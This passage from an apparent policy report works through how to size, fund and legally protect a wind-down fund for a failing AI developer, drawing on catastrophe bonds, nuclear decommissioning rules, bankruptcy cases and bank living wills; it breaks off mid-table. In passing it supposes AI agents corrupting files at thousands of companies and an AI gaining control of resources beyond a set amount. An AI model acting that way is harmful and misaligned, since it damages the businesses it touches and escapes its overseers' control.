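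Nuclear power offers an encouraging precedent. Utilities that belong to the industry's mutual insurer must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares lessons from them. Trout describes a case in which a utility ignored the institute's warnings. The institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, which led to the chief executive's removal.

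AI developers may find this harder to copy, because they compete for the same customers and would have to show one another their failures. They could also agree to be lenient, or set standards that a new competitor can't afford. An outside regulator would need a seat on the board and access to the inspection reports. A mutual with five members also can't spread a loss widely, and in this example two $500 million incidents would empty it.

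### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond works differently from a reclamation bond. Investors put money into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a high yearly return, called a coupon. If a specified disaster happens, the money pays for the damage and the investors lose it. Otherwise, they get it back when the bond ends.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) works through the sums for AI. It assumes that investors expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year and, because the risk is new and hard to judge, want an extra return of four to six times that expected loss:

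coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would support between about $350 million ($50 million ÷ 0.14) and $500 million ($50 million ÷ 0.10) of cover. According to the article, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Developers with safer practices, as measured by an independent index, would pay a lower coupon.

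For a single developer, this is no cheaper than a cash deposit, which costs 8 percent a year, or 10 percent including the 2 percent expected loss. The saving comes from letting one sum cover five developers. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed risk. If investors expected to lose 4 percent a year, the same formula would give a coupon of 20 to 28 percent, and $50 million would buy only about $180 million to $250 million of cover.

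Investors may want even more than that, because a disaster large enough to trigger the bond would probably also cause heavy losses on their AI shares. Hurricane bonds are attractive partly because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market. The article argues that investors could hedge by betting against technology stocks, and that a lack of buyers at a plausible price would be a useful warning about the risk.

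The bond also needs a trigger that investors and victims can both trust. A court judgment is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, allows fast payment but may not match the harm done. Paying when AI losses across the industry pass a certain total avoids arguments over blame but gives each developer less reason to be careful. The article suggests moving the money into escrow after a measurable event and releasing it once a court confirms liability, which is sensible for compensation but far too slow for cleanup.

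### Where the fund stops

Suppose a developer fails after its agents corrupt files at 2,000 companies. Stopping the agents and cleaning the affected systems costs $60 million, and the companies lose $3 billion in business. If a rule had required $50 million to be set aside for incidents, and all the other arrangements existed, the bill might be divided as follows.

| Who pays | Share of the bill | When the money arrives |
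|---|---|---|
| The developer's wind-down fund | First $50m of cleanup | Within days, before anyone settles who was at fault |
| A pay-first fund | Remaining $10m of cleanup | Within days, to be recovered later if possible |
| Ordinary liability insurance | First $500m of lost business | After a settlement or judgment |
| A mutual or catastrophe bonds | Next $500m | After the agreed trigger |
| Other developers' contributions or a government | Remaining $2bn | Possibly years later |

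The wind-down fund therefore pays only for cleanup, even if victims have other strong claims, and only up to a fixed sum, regardless of the incident's size. Without that cap, the developer would again have to post a bond against catastrophe.

Ordinary insurance is the only one of the five layers available to frontier developers today, and some insurers are trying to offer less of it. If the developer in this example failed tomorrow, the companies would probably have to clean up at their own expense, as Hugging Face seems to have done, and most of the $3 billion would go unpaid. A wind-down fund would cover less than 2 percent of the total bill, but it would pay for the work that keeps the rest from growing.

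## Calculating how large the fund must be

A developer can calculate most of the fund it needs from its wind-down plan. For each task in the plan, it multiplies what an outsider would charge per month by the number of months the task will take. It adds up these costs, then adds a contingency for the tasks that will cost more than expected and a reserve for incidents, which the plan can't itemise because they are unpredictable.

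As a formula:

*F* = (1 + *c*) × [*m* × (*s* − *r*) + *t*] + *I*

*F* is the size of the fund. The old model keeps running for *m* months at a serving cost of *s* a month, and customers pay *r* a month. The other tasks cost *t* in total. *c* is the contingency, and *I* is the incident reserve. If *r* is greater than *s*, the regulator should count the net serving cost as zero, because expected profit is an unreliable way to pay for guarding the weights.

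The incident reserve could be a percentile estimate, like the ones for offshore wells. Suppose experts see a 50 percent chance that a closure involves no incident, a 15 percent chance of an incident costing $10 million, 10 percent for $25 million, 15 percent for $60 million and 10 percent for $300 million. A reserve of $25 million would be enough in 75 percent of cases, which meets a P70 standard. A P90 reserve would be $60 million. These sums depend heavily on the experts' guesses. If they lowered the chance of no incident to 40 percent and added the other ten points to the $60 million incident, the P70 reserve would rise from $25 million to $60 million.

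### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented figures, a developer has failed and the regulator wants to keep its model running for three months while customers move to other systems.

| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Three months of service at $40m a month | $120m |
| Staff | $24m |
| Migration help for customers | $30m |
| Guarding the weights | $20m |
| Subtotal | $194m |
| With a 25% contingency | $242.5m |
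| With a $25m incident reserve | $267.5m |

Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter.

| Change to the example | Size of fund | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve months of service | $717.5m | +$450m |
| Customers still pay 70% of serving costs | $162.5m | −$105m |
| Contingency of 50% | $316m | +$48.5m |
| Staff costs double | $297.5m | +$30m |
| Cost of guarding the weights doubles | $292.5m | +$25m |
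| Incident reserve doubles | $292.5m | +$25m |

The fund's size depends most on how long the transition lasts and how much revenue continues during it. Without revenue, each extra month of service adds $50 million to the fund, including the contingency. If customers keep paying 70 percent of the serving costs, an extra month adds $15 million. A full year of service then needs a fund of $297.5 million, not much more than three months would need without revenue.

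The twelve-month figure is probably too low, because it includes only $24 million for staff. Keeping the same team for the whole year would cost $96 million and bring the fund to $807.5 million. Serving costs, however, should fall as customers leave. If use of the model declined steadily to nothing over three months, the service would cost $60 million and the fund could be $192.5 million, provided the server contracts let the developer pay for less computing as use falls.

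A regulator can save far more by offering the longest transition only to customers who need it. Three months would suit most business customers, but a hospital that has to validate a new model may need a year. Suppose such customers account for 5 percent of the model's use. Serving only them for the other nine months would add about $22.5 million to the fund, compared with $450 million for serving everyone. The real saving would be somewhat smaller, since a large model needs a minimum number of chips however few people use it.

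### Testing the figures against public accounts

The example's figure of $40 million a month is far too low for the largest developers. OpenAI's cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of running its models, was $3.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to a Chinese-language report by 龙 (2026), *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*. That is nearly $1.2 billion a month, about 29 times the figure in the example. Using it in the formula, with everything else unchanged, gives a fund of about $4.5 billion.

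The sum may already be out of date. OpenAI's revenue rose from $5.7 billion in that quarter to $10 billion in the third (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). If serving costs stayed at the same share of revenue, they reached about $2 billion a month. But these figures cover every OpenAI product, and a wind-down plan could drop some services immediately and limit free accounts. A regulator would need the serving cost of each product, which developers don't appear to publish.

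OpenAI's accounts show that in the first quarter its customers paid about 1.6 times what it cost to serve them. The company still lost a great deal of money overall, mainly because it also spent $8.6 billion on research and development, most of which would stop in a wind-down. If serving costs had stayed the same, OpenAI could have lost 57 percent of its revenue and still covered 70 percent of those costs. The 70 percent in the example is therefore plausible for a developer whose customers leave gradually.

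This revenue might not reach the people running the shutdown. Customers who have paid for a year in advance owe nothing more, a cloud partner may collect the payments from its own customers, and lenders may have a claim on whatever comes in. A regulator should count future revenue only if the contracts send it straight to the fund. Otherwise it should assume there will be none and return any money left in the fund after the shutdown. In the example, assuming no revenue adds $105 million to the fund. At the 8 percent assumed earlier, posting that sum in cash would cost the developer $8.4 million a year.

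The estimate should leave out the developer's long-term computing contracts. OpenAI had promised to buy an estimated $665 billion of computing through 2030, as 龙 reports, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion. No wind-down fund could cover contracts of that size, nor does it need to. The fund should pay only for the computing used during the wind-down, and suppliers should claim the rest in bankruptcy court.

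The $24 million for staff would pay 200 people $40,000 each a month for three months. That is less generous than it sounds, because AI engineers are also paid in shares. OpenAI's staff received more than $2.3 billion in share-based pay in the first quarter alone. Shares in a failed company won't persuade anyone to stay, so the estimate has to cover an engineer's full pay in cash.

The other inputs have less evidence behind them. If the developer has 10,000 business customers, $30 million of migration help would give each one $3,000, which might pay for a few days of an engineer's time. At the $2.4 million a year assumed earlier, $20 million would pay for guarding the weights for about eight years, but no custodian seems to advertise a price for this. The $25 million incident reserve would barely cover the middle estimate of what an outsider would pay for a log search like the one after the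 Hugging Face intrusion.

### How the nuclear regulator sets a minimum

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) doesn't need a detailed plan to decide how much a reactor owner must initially secure for decommissioning. Its *Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning* sets minimum amounts in January 1986 dollars, based on how much heat the reactor produces and whether it is a pressurised-water or boiling-water reactor.

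| Design | 3,400 megawatts of heat or more | 1,200 to 3,400 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Pressurised-water | $105m | $75m plus $8,800 per megawatt |
| Boiling-water | $135m | $104m plus $9,000 per megawatt |

The owner brings this sum up to date every year by multiplying it by

0.65*L* + 0.13*E* + 0.22*B*

*L*, *E* and *B* are the number of times that the prices of labour, energy and burying radioactive waste have multiplied since 1986. The weights are each item's share of the original cost, which already included a 25 percent contingency. Short and Toyooka, in *Report on Waste Burial Charges*, work through the sum for a large pressurised-water reactor in Texas in 2024:

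$105m × (0.65 × 3.20 + 0.13 × 3.373 + 0.22 × 6.650) = $418m

A single price can largely determine the result. If the same reactor had to send all its waste to the burial site in South Carolina, where *B* is 39.197, the formula would give about $1.17 billion. Sending most of the waste to a cheaper site in Utah would cut that to about $560 million. For an AI developer, the equivalent of the burial price is the price of computing.

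The formula has tended to give less than a detailed estimate for the same reactor. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2012) compared the two for 12 reactors and found that the formula gave 57 to 76 percent of the detailed estimate at five and 84 to 103 percent at the other seven. More recent figures in NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report for Operating Power Reactor Licensees* suggest similar gaps. The owner of Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania gave a site-specific estimate of $921 million for Unit 1, while the formula gives $550 million for the neighboring Unit 2. The two reactors at Diablo Canyon in California have estimates of $1.38 billion and $1.29 billion, while the formula gives $570 million for each reactor at Palo Verde in Arizona.

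Detailed estimates can also be too low. Utility Dive describes a 2012 draft study of four dismantled reactors. Actual costs exceeded the original estimates by 100 to 250 percent for project management, decontamination and removal, insurance and regulatory work. The estimates for disposing of low-level waste were 50 to 75 percent too low. A 25 percent contingency would have covered little of these overruns. Project management and insurance costs also tend to grow when a job runs late, as an AI closure easily could.

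The NRC has nevertheless kept the formula. It had newer cost studies from 1993 to 1996 but did not use them to update the formula, and in 2013 its staff concluded that no change was needed. In the NRC's 2026 review, staff acknowledge that the minimums "do not represent the actual cost" of closing a plant, only the bulk of it. When GAO pressed the NRC to define "bulk", officials said in 2014 that it meant the low end of the range of costs.

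That use of a formula is defensible when there is plenty of time to correct it. A reactor's owner has to produce a new estimate about five years before a planned closure, or within two years after an early one. The fund can also keep earning returns during decommissioning, which may take up to 60 years. Beaver Valley 1 had $360 million in trust at the end of 2024 and should have about $415 million when it shuts down in 2036, less than half of its estimated decommissioning cost. The NRC still found no shortfall, partly because it counts those later returns. A failed AI developer would have only a few months, so its fund would need to hold the full sum from the start.

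A reactor also stays the same size. The NRC can estimate the amount of work once and afterwards update only the prices, but the amount of work in an AI closure keeps changing. In the worked example, service makes up 62 percent of the subtotal, staff and migration help 28 percent, and guarding the weights 10 percent. If computing became half as expensive while wages rose by 5 percent, a nuclear-style adjustment would cut the subtotal by about 30 percent:

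0.62 × 0.5 + 0.28 × 1.05 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.70

But if customers used three times as much computing by then, the service would cost 50 percent more than before, and the cut would be a serious mistake. A formula for AI would therefore need to include both price and use, with use measured, for example, as the amount of computing the model used in its busiest recent month.

A single formula can also require unusual operators to set aside too much. In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting some new reactors use a cost estimate based on their own design instead, because the formula dates from when plants were large and could require more than a small plant needs, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The agency would still have to approve the estimate. An AI regulator could take a similar approach. It could set a minimum based on computing use, require more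 if the wind-down plan costs more, and allow less only after an independent reviewer has checked the plan.

### Costs that can and can't be priced

The arithmetic can make every input look equally reliable. In the table below, "now" means a developer could get a quote or find the price on an existing bill, and "within wide limits" means two competent people might reach figures several times apart. These classifications are judgments based on the evidence so far.

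| Cost | Can anyone price it? | What would improve the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A month of service at current use | Now | Already on the cloud bills |
| Storing encrypted copies of the weights | Now | Already on the cloud bills |
| Closing channels, cancelling keys and sending notices | Now, after a rehearsal | Staff hours recorded in the rehearsal |
| Keeping staff after a failure | Within wide limits | Signed agreements that state the cash bonus for staying |
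| Helping customers move | Within wide limits | Support hours and moving times from past retirements |
| Revenue during the wind-down | Within wide limits | Payment records from AI companies that have failed |
| Guarding the weights for years | Within wide limits | Firm quotes from several custodians |
| Investigating and cleaning up a contained incident | Within wide limits | A shared record of what each incident cost both sides |
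| Tracing code that spreads by itself, or limiting harm from stolen weights | Not priceable | Several well-documented cases, which nobody should want |
| A catastrophe | Not priceable | Probably nothing before the event |

Developers could provide better evidence for several of these items within a year or two at little cost. They regularly retire models, and each time they could record how many hours staff worked, how quickly customers left and how many asked for help. A planned retirement is easier than a bankruptcy, so these figures would be a lower limit, but they would be better than a guess. A regulator could require developers to submit them within, say, 60 days of each retirement.

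Incident costs will take longer to estimate, because a single case like the Hugging Face intrusion can't show how much they vary. Developers could report their costs in confidence to the regulator, which would publish only the range.

Capping incident cleanup is a more honest way to handle the items at the bottom of the table than raising the contingency. A higher contingency would be misleading, because 50 percent, or even 200 percent, has no connection to what a catastrophe might cost.

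An estimate can also be too low because it omits a task. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1988) found that the NRC's original estimates were too low because they excluded shipping spent fuel and demolishing buildings that weren't radioactive. The NRC's rules also did not cover cleanup after an accident. Before approving the price of each task in an AI closure, a regulator should check the developer's task list against its inventory of copies and services.

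### When to recalculate

Reactor owners adjust their estimates once a year, which would be too slow for AI. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that its computing would cost around $600 billion, and by July its own figure was $856 billion, a 43 percent rise in five months (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). These figures were long-range plans, not serving costs, but actual sales have moved just as quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 percent between the first and second quarters of 2026, and by about 47 percent in the third.

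A developer should therefore update the service part of the formula every quarter using its cloud bills and review the whole estimate once a year. Some events should prompt an update before the quarter ends.

A jump in users is the simplest reason to recalculate the fund. The rule could require a new calculation whenever the monthly serving cost rises by 25 percent. If use of the model in the worked example doubled, the fund would have to grow from $267.5 million to $417.5 million, even if no other cost changed.

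New uses in critical services can affect the size of the fund as much as new users. If hospitals or payment systems start to depend on the model, some customers will need a longer transition. Extending service from three months to six for everyone would also bring the fund to $417.5 million, or to $717.5 million if use had already doubled. That expense is a strong reason to identify the critical customers and extend service only for them. Giving agents access to new kinds of systems should also prompt a review, because it raises the likely cost of an incident.

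If the developer releases the weights, it no longer has to pay to keep them secret, which saves $25 million in the example, including the contingency. Some customers can run their own copies, so they may need less time. But the developer can no longer withdraw the model, and if the regulator responds by raising the incident reserve from $25 million to $60 million, the fund must be $10 million larger overall. The developer should make this calculation before the release, since it can't undo the release afterward.

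A developer should have perhaps 30 days to add money when the required amount rises, but should get money back only after an independent check and two quarters of lower costs. Otherwise a brief dip in use could release money just before a failure. Developers also shouldn't be able to choose whichever method gives the lower amount each year. A newer rule for reactors, eCFR's *Annual adjustments to cost estimates for decommissioning*, lets owners use either a generic adjustment factor or their own, but the NRC must have approved their own factor as part of the plan.

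### Who supplies the figures

Nearly all the figures in the formula come from the developer, which saves money if they are low. A developer that posts cash and understates a $267.5 million fund by 30 percent saves about $6.4 million a year at an annual rate of 8 percent. It could do this without lying, through assumptions that may each look reasonable. For example, it could assume that customers will leave quickly, that engineers will stay for their normal pay, and that computing will cost what the company pays today under a large discount that ends when it fails.

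Outsiders have had little to check such claims against. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public through *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026), which reported on documents Zitron had seen. Disclosure should improve as developers sell shares to the public, as Anthropic set out to do in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But company accounts normally give totals for the whole business, not the cost of running one model.

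Even published totals depend on how companies define costs and revenue. For the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million but an adjusted operating margin of 15 percent, which excludes some costs. Dina notes that Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. A wind-down rule would need its own definitions of serving cost and continuing revenue, or two developers with identical businesses could have to set aside very different sums.

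The regulator could get the bills directly from the cloud companies and ask a second supplier to quote for the same work. A surety's estimate is also worth having, even if the developer decides to post cash.

NRC staff independently analyse each owner's funding report, but such checks can become a formality. Between 2008 and 2010, staff compared owners' reported balances with their bank statements. GAO later found that more than a third of the results lacked clear or consistent documentation, and that some reviewers had written little more than "no problem".

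The best check on a developer's estimate is what previous retirements cost. After each retirement, an auditor could compare the estimate with the actual cost and set the developer's next contingency accordingly. A developer whose last few retirements cost 40 percent more than it predicted would have to add at least 40 percent, while one whose estimates were accurate could stay at 25 percent. This would give developers a reason to estimate honestly, and within a few years the regulator would have the cost records it now lacks.

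## Who takes control when the developer fails

Even an adequate wind-down fund helps only if someone has the authority to spend it. When a company fails, control passes from its directors to its lenders, a court and eventually a buyer, and shutting down an AI system safely is nobody's first priority.

### From the first missed payment to the sale

A failing developer's directors are still in charge when the trouble starts, and they have good reason to keep quiet and look for new investors, because customers and engineers would leave if they announced a closure. UKCloud, a British company that hosted computer systems for public bodies, went into liquidation in October 2022. According to Computer Weekly (2022), the company's accounts had shown more than a year earlier that it needed £30 million to keep trading.

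Lenders and suppliers then demand their money. A lender with a claim on the developer's bank account may be able to empty it, and a cloud company can suspend servers that nobody has paid for. The developer may also depend on lenders it has never dealt with, because separate companies often own the data centres and borrow to build them. *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?*, a November 2026 essay in Internet Policy Review, describes one such company, which borrowed $27.3 billion for a campus in Louisiana that Meta agreed to lease. The contracts set out how investors are repaid if Meta leaves, but they don't ensure that services running there could continue or move.

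A court takes charge when the developer files for bankruptcy. Under Chapter 11, the procedure Character.ai used, the managers usually keep running the company. Under Chapter 7, a trustee takes over and sells the assets. Either filing starts an automatic stay, which stops creditors from seizing the company's property. An exception lets government agencies enforce safety laws during the stay, but as the U.S. Supreme Court described it in *Midlantic* (1986), it covers only "nonmonetary" judgments.

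Whether the stay freezes the wind-down fund depends on who owns the money. A reserve in the developer's own account freezes with everything else, while a separate trust, a letter of credit or a surety bond should remain available. A late payment into a trust is less secure, because US law lets a bankrupt company's estate recover some payments that favoured one creditor in the 90 days before the filing. Lenders could therefore try to reclaim money that a regulator had demanded at the last minute.

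| Stage | Who decides | How the fund could be blocked | How the plan could stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash runs short | Directors | They put off a required payment into it | Nobody wants to announce a closure |
| Creditors press their claims | Lenders and suppliers | A lender seizes cash that isn't in separate custody | The cloud company suspends the servers |
| Bankruptcy filing | A court, with the managers or a trustee | Creditors dispute who owns it | Unusual spending needs the court's approval |
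| Staff leave | The managers or trustee | Nobody can produce the documents for a claim | Nobody knows how to stop the agents safely |
| Sale | The court and the winning bidder | The buyer wants it included in the purchase | The buyer drops the plan |

### Who paid when three technology companies failed

UKCloud's customers included government departments, health trusts and police forces. A minister wrote in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2022) that public services were the priority and that taxpayers shouldn't have to bail out a private company. The government let the company fail but paid to keep its servers running while customers left. The Cabinet Office's *Contingent Liabilities* (2023) put the peak funding at £20 million.

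Customers also paid, because a liquidator may not run a company at a loss. About a week into November, UKCloud's liquidator raised prices roughly sevenfold and backdated the increase to the start of the month. *Cabinet Office warned of ‘serious risk’ to services* (Trendall, 2022) quotes a software supplier to the health service that had estimated it would need three months to move. If the new prices had lasted that long, a customer that had been paying £50,000 a month would have owed about £900,000 extra.

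Every customer had moved by February 2023, and the minister reported no unexpected disruption to public services, according to Data Center Dynamics' *No unexpected disruptions to public services from UKCloud collapse*. The government had recovered £2.5 million by April 2024, leaving a cost of £17.5 million, according to PublicTechnology's *UKCloud collapse has cost Cabinet Office £17.5m so far* (2024). The closure took less than four months, and that cost was equal to 46 percent of the company's last published annual revenue.

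When Cyxtera, a US data-centre operator, filed for Chapter 11 in June 2023, some of its existing lenders committed up to $200 million to fund it during the case. The company kept running and reported no interruption. Lenders do this when they expect to recover more from a running business than from a closed one. They might not expect that of an AI developer that loses money on every new model.

Builder.ai, which sold AI-assisted software development, had no such help. It entered insolvency proceedings in 2025 after its lender seized most of its cash. Internet Policy Review found few published details about what happened to customers' unfinished projects.

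In the essay, Claudia Koon Ghee Wee calls the underlying problem the *continuity-funding gap*. It is the difference between the money needed to keep running, move or safely close a service and the money somebody can lawfully spend in time. A company can have a gap even when it still has cash. If a developer needs $30 million for the next two weeks and has $200 million in an account that a lender has frozen, the gap is the full $30 million.

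In the earlier example, computing and staff cost $48 million a month. The $60 million of cash in the proposed mixed fund would last a little over five weeks, so the sureties would have to pay the rest before it ran out. UKCloud's funding gap closed only because a government was willing to pay, and UKCloud's customers were public bodies. A developer whose customers are mostly private companies has less reason to expect a government to pay.

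### Whether closure duties come before creditors

If a fund turns out to be too small, the regulator needs a claim on whatever the developer has left. Courts in the United States and Canada have dealt with this problem in pollution cases.

William Kovacs ran a company that operated a hazardous-waste site in Hamilton, Ohio. In 1979 he agreed to a court order to remove the waste but didn't comply. Ohio then had a court-appointed manager, called a receiver, take over the site and his assets, and Kovacs later filed for personal bankruptcy. In *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the cleanup order had become a debt that bankruptcy could cancel, because the receiver controlled the site and Ohio could seek only money from Kovacs. The court did not decide what would have happened if he had filed before the receiver took over, and it stressed that anyone in possession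 of the site still had to obey environmental law.

*Midlantic* concerned Quanta Resources, a company that had accepted waste oil contaminated with toxic PCBs at sites in New York and New Jersey. Its bankruptcy trustee abandoned both sites because they would cost more to clean up than they were worth. At the New York site, which held 70,000 gallons of the oil in leaking containers, the trustee dismissed the 24-hour guards and shut off the fire-suppression system. New York spent about $2.5 million on the cleanup.

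The court ruled 5 to 4 that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards. A footnote limits this to "imminent and identifiable harm" and excludes speculative future violations. The court didn't decide whether New York would get its $2.5 million back before other creditors were paid. The dissenters argued that public authorities could step in once they had notice, and that forcing a cleanup would put the state's budget ahead of the company's other creditors.

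Canada's Redwater judgment goes further. Redwater, an Alberta oil company, failed in 2015 owing its bank about C$5.1 million. It had 127 wells, pipelines and facilities, of which 72 were inactive or spent. Its receiver, who later became its trustee, kept the 32 most valuable to sell and repay the bank, and disowned the rest. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled 5 to 2 that the sale proceeds had to pay for closing the sites before any creditor got anything, according to its *Case in Brief* (2019). The majority treated closure as a duty to the public. A regulator enforcing such a duty isn't a creditor, so its order doesn't have to wait for creditors to be repaid.

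The Redwater ruling didn't require the trustee to use its own money, so the public still bore whatever the company's assets couldn't cover. The majority noted that the environmental damage affected Redwater's only substantial assets (judgment reprinted in Gregory's *Book of Authorities of the Applicants*). Later Alberta rulings have treated a bankrupt oil company's assets as a single pool, according to OHS Insider's *Extending the Redwater super priority principle beyond the oil and gas industry*. Courts have also applied the priority outside oil and gas, in a case covered by Bennett Jones' *Supreme Court Of Canada Dismisses Leave-On-Leave In Mantle Materials Group* (2024). But a private landowner can't use it, and it applies only in formal insolvency, according to Girgis's *How Qualex Restricted the Scope of Redwater*.

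A regulator can also lose the priority by acting like a creditor. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Expanding Redwater Beyond Oil And Gas* (2019) contrasts Redwater with AbitibiBowater, a paper company whose properties a province had expropriated. The province issued cleanup orders with unrealistic deadlines, hoping to deduct the cost from the compensation the company was claiming. The Supreme Court of Canada treated those orders as debts.

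Under these tests, a wind-down law that lets the regulator bill the developer could weaken the regulator's claim on the developer's remaining assets. Coal bonds assume that the regulator can finish the work itself and bill the operator for any shortfall. But US courts consider whether an agency can do this when they decide if a cleanup order is merely a debt, according to Holland & Knight (2020). In 2009 an appeals court held that Apex Oil's cleanup duty survived its bankruptcy because the law didn't let the government take money instead, as the American Bankruptcy Institute's *RCRA Clean-Up Injunction Is Not Dischargeable in Bankruptcy* explains.

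The law could address this by giving the regulator a lien, a claim on specific assets. In her concurrence in *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), Justice O'Connor wrote that Ohio still had some recourse against Kovacs' assets, and that state law generally determines what kind of interest a state has in them. But a lien on a failed developer's chips or weights would be weak security, for the reasons given earlier. Collecting enough money before launch is much safer than relying on any of these cases.

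### Would an AI shutdown count as public safety?

*Midlantic* protects existing laws, so an AI regulator couldn't rely on it until a legislature had created a shutdown duty. Even then, only some of the work in a wind-down plan would fit the court's reasoning. No court appears to have ruled on any part of that work, so the table gives a judgment on each.

| Closure duty | Fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
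| Stopping agents that can still enter hospital or bank systems | Good | The danger is immediate, and an auditor can list the systems |
| Guarding the weights of a model with dangerous skills | Fair | It resembles guarding Quanta's oil, but a court might call theft speculative |
| Keeping logs of an incident that is still spreading | Fair | Other victims need them to find the damage |
| Running the service for hospitals until they can move | Doubtful | Patients may be at risk, but the trustee would have to operate a business |
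| Moving ordinary customers | Poor | Their losses are mostly financial |

A legislature could improve these odds by naming specific hazards in the law. For example, it could forbid anyone to leave the weights of a listed model unguarded or an agent running without a supervisor. A judge could then identify both the harm and the remedy, whereas a requirement that a developer "close its systems responsibly" would give the judge little to enforce.

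Even a strong legal duty doesn't give a trustee the money to carry it out. *Midlantic* might stop a trustee from abandoning a server that holds model weights, but someone would still have to pay for guards and electricity, and a trustee with no funds can't do that even under a court order.

### What a buyer gets, and who has to approve

A US bankruptcy court can approve a sale of the developer's assets "free and clear" of earlier claims, which attracts bidders and speeds up the sale. But the buyer gets only what the developer owned, which may be hard to establish with AI. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) points out that an AI company may combine its own code and data with licensed software, datasets and models.

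Many of those licences can't pass to a buyer without the licensor's consent. Some courts, including those in the federal circuits that cover Delaware and California, don't let a bankrupt company keep such a licence without consent, even if it has no plan to transfer it. Many AI developers are based in California, where a data supplier could hold up a sale or reorganisation by refusing to agree. It is also unclear what happens to weights trained on licensed data. Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues note in *AI Assets in Bankruptcy* that some data licences restrict the commercial use of anything developed from the data, and that courts haven't yet directly addressed how this applies to AI training.

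The weights are probably protected mainly as a trade secret, which loses its value once it gets out. Serious bidders will want to test the model before they pay for it. They should do so by sending it requests on the developer's servers, because any bidder that receives a copy of the weights could leak them.

User data can be sold too. If a sale includes personal data, the court can appoint a privacy ombudsman, who can advise the court but can't veto the sale. In Character.ai's case, the draft contract left out the privacy conditions the states had asked for.

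The legal literature offers limited guidance on what happens when a frontier developer fails. Chafetz and colleagues exclude companies that both build and serve their own models. In June 2026, Morgan Lewis found almost no precedents, and Builder.ai's bankruptcy concerned alleged fraud more than ownership of the AI.

Besides the court, several agencies may have to approve the buyer. Above a certain price, the parties must notify the US antitrust authorities and wait 15 days, less than for most mergers. Character.ai's price was well below that threshold. If the buyer is foreign, a government committee may review the sale for national security risks, which can take 45 days, plus another 45 for a full investigation. The June order against Fable 5 suggests that a buyer with foreign staff might also need an export licence. In the worked example, computing and staff during a 90-day review would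 cost $144 million, far more than the cash in the mixed fund.

None of these reviews specifically tests whether the buyer can run the model safely or pay to close it later. Alberta's oil regulator normally refuses to transfer a licence if the transfer would leave either company with closure liabilities greater than its assets. An AI regulator could similarly withhold permission to operate the model until the buyer had posted its own fund and adopted the wind-down plan. The regulator would have to be ready to close the system if no bidder qualified, so the developer's fund should stay in place until the buyer's is available.

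### What banks and payment firms plan in advance

Since the 2008 financial crisis, US law has required the largest banks to file living wills, which are plans for closing or breaking up the bank in an orderly way. A plan lists the bank's critical operations, how to keep them running and how much cash they would need. The biggest banks also set triggers tied to cash and capital, so that the parent company acts while there is still enough money to carry out the plan.

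Bank regulators can reject a weak wind-down plan. In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks, found that five large banks' plans were not credible. That December they restricted Wells Fargo's expansion because it hadn't fixed all the problems. An AI regulator could have a similar power to delay a launch or limit new customers until the developer's plan passed a test.

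British payment firms are a closer model for smaller developers. The Financial Conduct Authority expects them to plan for winding down and to keep customers' money separate from their own. If one fails, a court can appoint a special administrator, whose objectives include returning that money as soon as possible. But the authority says that payment firms that failed between 2018 and mid-2023 had on average 65 percent less than they owed their customers. Stricter rules that took effect in May 2026 require monthly reports, audits and a file of the records an administrator would need.

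The bank failures of 2023 tested living wills, and the results were disappointing. Silicon Valley Bank filed its first one with the FDIC in December 2022. Three months later, customers withdrew $42 billion in a day and the bank failed. No acceptable buyer appeared that weekend, so the government guaranteed all the deposits, and the FDIC ran a temporary "bridge" bank until it found a buyer about two weeks later. The Bank of England sold the British subsidiary to HSBC for £1 that same weekend. Swiss authorities had prepared a plan for closing or restructuring Credit Suisse, but chose a state-backed takeover by its rival UBS.

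Officials in all three countries improvised, but they had the legal power to take control within days, and the FDIC had a fund it could spend immediately. An AI regulator would have neither that power nor such a fund unless the law provided them. It should therefore focus less on predicting how a developer will fail than on having signed contracts, current lists of systems and keys, and the authority to act over a weekend.

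### Triggers that work before the money is gone

Financial tests can miss a failure. Alberta checked every month whether an oil company's assets covered its closure liabilities and demanded a deposit if they didn't. One company, Redwater, passed until after it had gone into receivership, so it never paid a deposit. An AI developer could also fail with long warning or almost none. UKCloud's accounts gave more than a year's warning, while Silicon Valley Bank collapsed within two days of announcing a large loss.

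A wind-down rule could use three triggers. If the developer's freely available cash fell below six months of spending, the regulator would send inspectors to check the fund, the backups and the list of agents. If the developer missed a payment to a cloud company, or had only one month of cash left, the trustee would start paying for servers from the fund. If the developer filed for bankruptcy, the successor named in the plan would step in, unless it already had.

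The first trigger should be confidential, because news of it could drive away customers whose payments the developer needs. A company with publicly traded shares might have to disclose it anyway. The first trigger should lead only to an inspection, because there will be false alarms when a young company runs low on cash and then raises billions.

### Who could step in

| Candidate | Main advantage | Main weakness |
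|---|---|---|
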